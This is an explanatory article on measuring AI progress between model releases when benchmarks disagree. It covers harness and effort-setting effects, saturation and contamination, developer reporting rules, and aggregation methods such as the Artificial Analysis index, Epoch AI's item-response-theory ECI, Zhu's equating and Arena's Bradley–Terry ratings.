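# Measuring AI progress from one model release to the next when benchmarks disagree

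## What comparing two model releases involves

The AI models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and code. Their developers offer them to the public as chatbots, programming assistants or services that other software can call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers release new versions every few weeks. Each major announcement includes a table of test results, mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare different models.

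Benchmark results rarely all favor the same model. A new model may lead on research mathematics and trail on a broad exam. Whether it is better than its predecessor or its rivals, and by how much, then depends on how evaluators obtain and analyze the scores.

### How a score comes about

SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a programming test with 500 problems. Each problem is an issue that was reported in an open-source software project and later fixed by the project's programmers. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. The evaluator then runs two sets of checks that the model never sees. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the second passed on the old code and must still pass, in case the change broke something else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)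 explains that a problem counts as solved only if every check passes.

An evaluator running a benchmark chooses the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness in the answers, the tools the model can use and the company whose servers run it. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, covers these choices. Some hardly matter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, different prompts and randomness settings moved one model's average between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain on such a short test. On tests where a model works through many steps, the harness had the most influence. The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits during a test. Swapping the harness on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's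 GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, provides a more drastic case. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Under the standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard harness tests every developer's model through the same plain interface, while the alternative shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

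Scores can also depend on the effort setting, which is how much computation a model may spend reasoning before it answers. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at low effort. With the other harness, the setting made almost no difference, and scores at all six levels were between 96.7% and 99.9%. A claim that a model "scores 60% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore incomplete without the harness and effort setting. Even a reported setting may not have been applied. Epoch AI found that the effort setting didn't reach an open model through one access route, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

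### What a developer publishes

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, has a fairly typical table comparing five models on fourteen tests. The column for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is blank for seven of the tests. According to a footnote, each company's score on one cybersecurity test comes from its own set of tasks, so the scores in that row are hardly comparable.

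Companies also follow different rules when they report scores. Anthropic reports each model at its highest available effort unless it notes otherwise, while OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best score at any effort. The two rules can give different scores. With the more generous harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra got 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high", two levels below the maximum. The two companies also publish different scores for the same model on the same test. On Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks, OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra and Anthropic reports 68.1%.

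Two announcements may also have few tests in common, which makes them hard to compare. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less for measurement than to tell a story of progress. The counts don't prove that motive, since a company that sells coding tools has an honest reason to favor coding tests.

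Comparing releases also requires knowing which model each score belongs to. A release is a model version that a developer makes available, unlike its internal models, which outsiders can't test. Some models fall in between. In April 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organizations use its Mythos model, and less than three months later it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Those safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason, and that on one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 avoids this problem by filling several cells in the Fable column with scores from Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, but ordinary customers won't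 get that performance.

### From hard to saturated

A benchmark is informative only while some models fail where others succeed. It is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. That maximum can be below 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020, when the best model scored 43.9% on it. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

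ARC-AGI-3 followed the same course much faster. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) introduced the benchmark on March 25, 2026, and reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. By July 29, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported on September 3 that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a custom adapter. The best score therefore rose from near zero to near perfect in a little over five months if the adapter result counts, but the standard harness still leaves some room for improvement.

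Five months is quick but may no longer be unusual. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that most current benchmarks stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two.

Tests also become less reliable over time through contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because many of the checks rejected correct solutions. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that OpenAI withdrew that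 recommendation in July after finding roughly 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken.

### Two models, three tests

Even when nobody has made a mistake, everyone uses the same harness, and the scores contain no chance error, either of two models can come out ahead.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 95 | 70 |
| Test 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Test 3 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 65 | 58 |

A has the higher average by seven points, but B scores higher on two of the three tests and has the higher median (62 against 60).

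The scores alone don't determine which rule to use. Averaging counts a point on one test the same as a point on any other, and A's lead comes entirely from Test 1. If Test 1 gets a share *w* of the total weight and the other two tests split the rest evenly, A is ahead when 95*w* + 50(1 − *w*) > 70*w* + 52(1 − *w*), or when *w* > 2/27 (about 7.4%). A therefore leads under most weightings people would think of. But if someone drops Test 1, for example because they suspect contamination, B leads 52 to 50 on average.

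Benchmarks in published results can disagree about which model is better. In OpenAI's announcement, Astra beats Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but loses by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Even a single test can give conflicting results when it is scored in two ways. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic reports that its Fable 5.2 beats its Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a list of criteria. But Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, by 1800 to 1785, on an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players from their wins and losses.

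### Order, size and rate

People who argue about whether a new model is "a big improvement" are often arguing about different things. They may be asking which of two models is better (order), how much better it is (size), or how fast the best models are improving (rate). Each question requires more from a measure than the one before.

To rank models, a measure only has to give the better model a higher score. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the ranking on that test, as long as higher scores stay higher.

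Measuring the size of an improvement, rather than just ranking the models, requires an interval scale, on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. It is unclear whether benchmark percentages qualify. Rises from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but the first cuts the model's failures by a fifth and the second by two thirds. Differences in test conditions are also more likely to distort the size of a gap than the order of the models. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had itself printed the comparison without a warning. With the standard harness for both, Astra still leads, but the gap shrinks from about 92 points to about 55.

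Measuring the rate of progress requires improvements whose sizes stay comparable over years. If the frontier moved ten points in six months and then ten points in four, progress has sped up only if the later ten points represent as much improvement as the earlier ten. Usually the later points come from a different test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how each saturated benchmark is replaced by a harder one whose scores don't connect to the old ones, so there is no long trend line to draw. Measuring a rate also requires dates, and it's not clear which date to use for a model like Mythos, which a few organizations had in April and the public got in a safeguarded version in June.

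Lee describes a case from early 2026 in which only one of the three questions could be answered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee was willing to call the model better than its predecessors but not to say by how much, and so could not tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

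### Five ways of answering

One way to handle disagreement between benchmarks is to combine their scores. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale estimated from scores on dozens of benchmarks (59, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*).

On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

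METR measures models in human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete at a stated rate, usually 50%.

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, test models on work that people get paid to do. The choice of test can matter a great deal. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that two models scored about the same on its own index but were well apart when it graded their work by hand.

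Some critics would reject any single scale and keep the results separate. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* comes close to this view when it objects to "imposing fake meaning" on scores, though it objects less to measures that directly estimate a real-world quantity, such as METR's time horizon.

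## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Each benchmark covers a narrow set of skills and soon stops separating the best models. People who favor pooling benchmarks argue that it can make up for both limits when the same models have taken more than one test. If some models have taken both an old test and a newer, harder one, an evaluator can use their scores to work out how much harder the new one is. With enough of these overlaps, the evaluator can place models from different years on one scale, even if those models have no test in common.

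*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of single tests failing to separate models. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. A joined scale also lets researchers measure how long each model led. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 led all other models for about a year after March 2023, and o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

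### A weighted average

The simplest way to pool scores is to average them, as Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does in its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, from November 2026. They fall into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
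|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that run over several weeks | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
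| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks at the command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making up answers) | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. After this conversion, the 15-point Elo gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 comes to about a tenth of a point on the index.

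Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights, so anyone who dislikes them can apply others. It also runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, so a developer can't leave out a bad result.

The precision of the Artificial Analysis index is harder to judge. The announcement of an earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the leaders' scores as whole numbers without intervals. Some of the tests are so short that a few tasks can produce a one-point lead. In the current version, one CritPt problem is worth 0.25 points and one Terminal-Bench-Science task is worth 0.21, so four or five tasks are enough.

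### When the tests change

An average of test scores is comparable over time only if the tests stay the same, and Artificial Analysis has to replace them as they saturate. On May 31, 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 60 on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, according to lmlearning.cn's copy of the ranking, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis gave them 56 and 55 on version 4.1. The models were the same, but the company had replaced several tests with newer versions, dropped another test and changed the weights.

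Although both models lost five points, subtracting five from every old score doesn't work, because a version change can lower models' scores by different amounts. This happened in the earlier change from version 3.0 to 4.0. Under version 3.0, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were tied at 73, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70, as Aigazine reported. Under version 4.0, the three scored 51, 48 and 49, drops of 22, 25 and 21 points. Opus 4.5 went from three points behind Gemini to one point ahead.

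Scores can change even when the list of tests stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one dataset, and scores rose slightly. The company has published nine versions of the index in 2026, and by November none of the ten tests in January's version remained in its original form. Raschka, who reuses the scores in a gallery of models, records the date of each download because the scores can change.

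Artificial Analysis can rerun current models whenever it changes the index, so it ranks them fairly on any given day, but scores from different years are not comparable.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different exams in different years. They usually solve it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that uses the pattern of answers to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A right answer to a hard question then counts as stronger evidence of ability than a right answer to an easy one.

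In its standard form, the theory works with single questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. Each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected failure rate) by exp(α).

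To see how a shared model joins two tests, suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. Model P took only the old test and scored 50%. Model Q took only the new one and also scored 50%. Model R took both, scoring 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one. By the formula, R's capability is 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 8.5 points below the new test's, so the new test is about 30 points harder. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so Q is about 30 points more capable than P, although they never took the same test.

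One shared model is enough here only because the example gives the slopes. If the slopes are unknown, at least two shared models are needed, and a reliable link requires many more because real scores are noisy.

Overlaps determine only relative positions. Expected scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled the whole scale and halved the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale's position and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

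The method also changes what an evaluator should do with a saturated test. Artificial Analysis removes saturated tests, whereas Epoch AI keeps old ones such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it needs them to place older models on the scale. Epoch AI charts GSM8K with OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, and FrontierMath to show how the three tests cover successive parts of the scale. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, at medium effort, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath.

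### Steep and shallow tests

Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's documentation have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the first in the series of puzzle benchmarks that led to ARC-AGI-3, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
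| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, and the last two are calculated from the formula. For a model with a combined score of 174, α(C − D) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 28.6, or about 6.0, so the formula gives an ARC-AGI score of 1/(1 + exp(−6.0)), or 99.8%. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra.

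ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML does between 140 and 150 on the ECI, because its scores rise more steeply. A model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. At the current frontier, WeirdML separates models better. The gap between the two leaders is about four percentage points on WeirdML, but only half a percentage point on ARC-AGI, which is too little to measure.

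Even a four-point gap may not be enough to separate two models on a single test, so telling them apart with any confidence requires a group of tests. Epoch AI expects scores to scatter around the curve, and it starts by assuming that a typical benchmark's scatter is about 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%. At an ECI of 169, its formula then gives a scatter of 1.7 percentage points for ARC-AGI and nearly 7 for WeirdML.

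### Fitting the index

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so Epoch AI estimates them together. Its Bayesian method starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the scores to work out which are plausible. For capabilities and difficulties, the starting ranges are wide and flat. The fit uses no release dates, developer names or computing budgets, so any upward trend in capability comes from the scores.

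The scatter follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level, the standard deviation is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. Each benchmark has its own σ, so a result on a noisy benchmark has less influence than the same result on a consistent one.

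A computer program then draws thousands of sets of values, with more plausible sets coming up more often. Epoch AI converts each set to the ECI scale, reports the average as the model's ECI, and gives a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The model's capability has a 90% chance of lying in that interval, assuming the formula is right and the tests are well chosen.

Epoch AI gives a model a score only if at least four of its normalized benchmark results fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Results close to 0 or 1 contain little information about capability, so a model with only such results could get almost any score. If a model qualifies, all its results count toward its score, including the extreme ones.

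The 2025 version used the same curve with simpler statistics. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This method weighted noisy and consistent benchmarks equally. They also required four results per model, but accepted scores anywhere between 0 and 1. In September 2026, Epoch AI still calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which here meant refitting the index 500 times on resampled data.

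The 2025 ECI scored each effort setting as a separate model, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Aigazine reported that in early 2026 Epoch AI switched to one score per model, based on its best result across settings. By September, Sonnet 4.5 had 146.9. The new rule probably explains part of that rise, and new tests and models may explain the rest, because Epoch AI refits the entire scale whenever data arrive. It warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. Unlike the Artificial Analysis index, the ECI moves old and new models onto the revised scale together, so two scores can be safely compared as long as they come from the same date.

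### Where the leading models stand

The most recent detailed intervals are from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, which predates both the switch to the Bayesian fit and the November records.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
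| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The four leading models scored within 1.5 points of each other on the index, and their intervals almost coincided. All four were well above GPT-5, but their scores were too close to show which was best.

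The intervals also grow with distance from the anchor models. GPT-5.1's is about 2 points wide and Fable 5's is more than 6. This is partly because Epoch AI fixes the scale at 130 and 150, so uncertainty about how far the scale should stretch is zero at those two scores and grows beyond them. Fable 5.2, at 174, is much further out than any model in the table. Its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is large compared with the gaps between the September leaders, but smaller than the width of a typical interval at the top of the table.

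### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues tested the approach on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and contributed some of its authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI itself is an independent product.

On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models' scores, and on those with more than 40, for 81%. That's a good result for a formula that gives each model a single number. But the formula was fitted to those same scores, so the result isn't evidence that it can predict new ones. Its errors also followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than expected on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. There is a separate dispute over whether a single ability exists at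 all.

Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding check using outside data, METR's time horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with a known horizon, then tested the line on the rest. The pooled score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Six benchmarks did better than the pooled score, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each had data for 13 models or fewer, and a near-perfect fit is much easier to get with so few. The pooled score therefore did better than the typical benchmark, and it covered about twice as many models as the six that beat it.

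The paper also used simulations to test whether the scale would reveal a sudden speed-up in progress, and it used the scale to estimate how quickly developers were reducing the computing power needed to reach the same capability. Its central estimate was a sixfold reduction per year, but estimates from three families of Llama models ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

### Equating on fixed benchmarks

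Epoch AI fits all benchmark results at once, so a new benchmark with few results can slightly distort the scale for all models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a method that prevents this. To estimate how quickly the price of AI falls after adjusting for improvements in quality, Zhu needed a measure of quality that stays stable across generations of tests.

Zhu first picked ten anchor benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each had at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and still separated the models released after that date. The first stage of the method estimates the difficulty and slope of only these ten benchmarks. The second stage holds those values fixed and places the other 54 benchmarks and all 782 models on the scale set by those ten. Exam boards call this kind of linking "equating".

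Zhu also models the noise differently from Epoch AI, which uses a beta distribution. Zhu converts each score to log-odds and assumes the same amount of scatter for every benchmark. A beta distribution failed on Zhu's data because many models had identical scores on the same test, so the fitting program could keep improving the fit by pushing the noise toward zero without ever reaching a best answer. Epoch AI's Bayesian version should avoid this problem because its starting assumptions make near-zero noise very unlikely.

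Despite these differences, the two methods mostly agree on the order of the models. Across 504 models, the rank correlation between Zhu's scale and the ECI is 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But both draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so some agreement is unsurprising.

Any flaw in a fixed anchor affects the whole scale, so Zhu checked whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years did equally well on each anchor. They did not on six of the nine anchors that could be checked. This is consistent with contamination, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

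Zhu then removed those six and refitted the scale. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them did. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 59% a year with all ten anchors and by about 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had committed to in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, the annual fall was 40% with all ten and 29% without the six, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment is good evidence that a pooled scale can rank models reliably, but it suggests that the sizes of the gaps between them are less reliable.

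### Thin links between tests

The combined score depends on models with results on more than one benchmark, and some benchmarks are more weakly connected than the number of scores suggests. In the 2025 data behind Epoch AI's chart, only five models had results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second. These scores are near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other, where a small error in a score produces a large error in estimated capability. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help connect the two, but there are no harder benchmarks to help place the newest and hardest ones. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

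Defenders of pooling can answer that Epoch AI gives priority to leading models and covers smaller ones less consistently. Zhu expected capability estimates to be least precise at the frontier but found the opposite, with a typical standard error of 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 for the strongest. However, Zhu's formula treats a score near the maximum as just as informative as one in the middle, so the standard errors reflect how many tests a model has taken, not whether those tests can still separate it from its rivals. The ECI's intervals, which do allow for saturation, are widest for the weakest models but also widen again toward the top.

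### Which tests go in, and which scores

Pooling benchmarks avoids having to choose which one to trust, but someone still has to decide which to include. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out tests scored by Elo rating because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting a benchmark in half and entering both halves would roughly double its influence.

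Artificial Analysis publishes the weights it assigns to benchmarks. The ECI has no preset weights, and a benchmark's influence on a model's score depends on the benchmark's slope, its noise and how close its difficulty is to the model's ability. This prevents anyone from choosing weights to favor a particular model, but it also makes it harder for readers to see why one model is ahead.

Users can fit the same formula to the tests they care about. Epoch AI, for example, publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The choice of tests may also matter less than it seems, at least for ranking. Zhu compared the rankings from every pair of anchor benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.81. The agreement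 is far from complete, but a reasonable change in the mix of tests is unlikely to reverse the ranking.

Missing scores are a more serious problem, because no model has taken every test and the ECI formula doesn't account for why a score is missing. If developers publish good results and withhold bad ones, the available scores overstate the model's ability. Suppose every published result for a model is 60% where a typical one would be 50%, on tests with slopes as shallow as WeirdML's. The model's estimated ECI would then be about 5 points too high, as much as the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

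Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, and says it reduces the effect by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. Of the 4,605 scores from the same collection that Zhu broke down by source, 23% came from Epoch AI, 34% from outside leaderboards and 26% from the models' own developers, while 17% had no clear source. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten anchor benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Selective reporting is therefore a bigger risk for comparisons with older models, which depend on those anchors, than for comparisons between current ones.

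### What a point means

An ECI of 174 doesn't by itself show what a model can do, but differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, which would make it an interval scale, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

But the equal spacing comes partly from the choice of curve. Someone could stretch the upper end of the scale, bend every benchmark's curve to match, and get exactly the same expected scores. The ECI uses the spacing that gives every benchmark's curve the same S-shape, which is a convenient choice. Zhu's experiment suggests that the spacing also depends on the choice of tests.

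Epoch AI mainly explains ECI scores by translating them into more familiar measures, such as expected scores on particular benchmarks. The scores can also be converted into time horizons. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, a model's time horizon is exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is its capability on their original scale, so the horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in *C*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was 5 points per doubling.

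By that rule, Fable 5.2 could handle tasks about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra could. But the rule is based on models no stronger than GPT-5, and Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5.

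## Asking people which answer they prefer

An index can combine only existing tests, each of which needs correct answers or a list of criteria. Arena needs neither, because its users vote for the answer they prefer.

Users bring their own questions, so a developer can't train a model on the exact test in advance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalog entry for 128,287 Arena comparisons, notes that two pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. Nobody has to write an answer key, so people can compare models on a condolence letter as easily as on algebra. Their votes can also reflect clarity, tone and whether an answer addresses what they meant, which answer keys usually don't cover. The test has no maximum score, because a better model can always beat the current leader.

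### From a question to a rating

In what Arena calls battle mode, the user types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user chooses one or calls it a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear immediately afterwards, and only votes cast before then count. If the user continues, the site picks a new pair. Votes between models that users picked themselves don't count either.

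Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating before a model joins the leaderboard. Developers can also test several unreleased versions under codenames. Critics object that this lets developers publish only the best version, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that new votes soon remove any advantage.

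Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records the filters. A limit on very common prompts removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to expose a model's identity removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

Arena's text leaderboard covered 422 models and 9,191,536 votes on November 18, 2026 (Arena, 2026). By June, Arena had reported more than 82 million votes across the whole site. Separate leaderboards cover web development, documents, search, images, video and work by AI agents. Users can filter the text leaderboard by category, including coding, expert-level prompts and eight occupational fields.

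### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one rating, *R*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The curve has the same S-shape as the one used in the ECI, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A logistic regression on all the votes finds the ratings that make the actual results most likely.

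Suppose A leads B by 35 points. A should then win 1/(1 + 10^(−35/400)) of the votes, or about 55%. To tell this from an even split, the chance error must be smaller than five percentage points. After *n* votes, the standard error of A's share is about 0.5/√*n*. With 400 votes, it is 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.9 percentage points, just narrow enough to exclude 50%.

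| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Votes needed to exclude an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 740 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 400 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

These counts ignore ties and assume that A and B face only each other, but Arena also uses their battles with other models to estimate their ratings. If a model's opponents have similar strength and well-measured ratings, its 95% interval after *n* votes is roughly ±680/√*n* points, so halving the interval takes about four times as many votes. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 4,255 votes in late November, the formula gives ±10, the same interval Arena reported.

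The rating model also assumes that differences in strength add up. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, A is 70 points above C and should beat it 60% of the time. A single rating can't represent a case where C does unusually well against A.

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists four models with top-ten ratings in both text and web development at the end of November.

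| Model | Text rating | Text place | Web development rating | Web development place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1 | 1769 ± 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 3 | 1765 ± 14 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 5 | 1820 ± 11 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 8 | 1822 ± 15 | 1 |

The two leaderboards have separate scales, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The effort settings of the two Claude models also differ between the columns.

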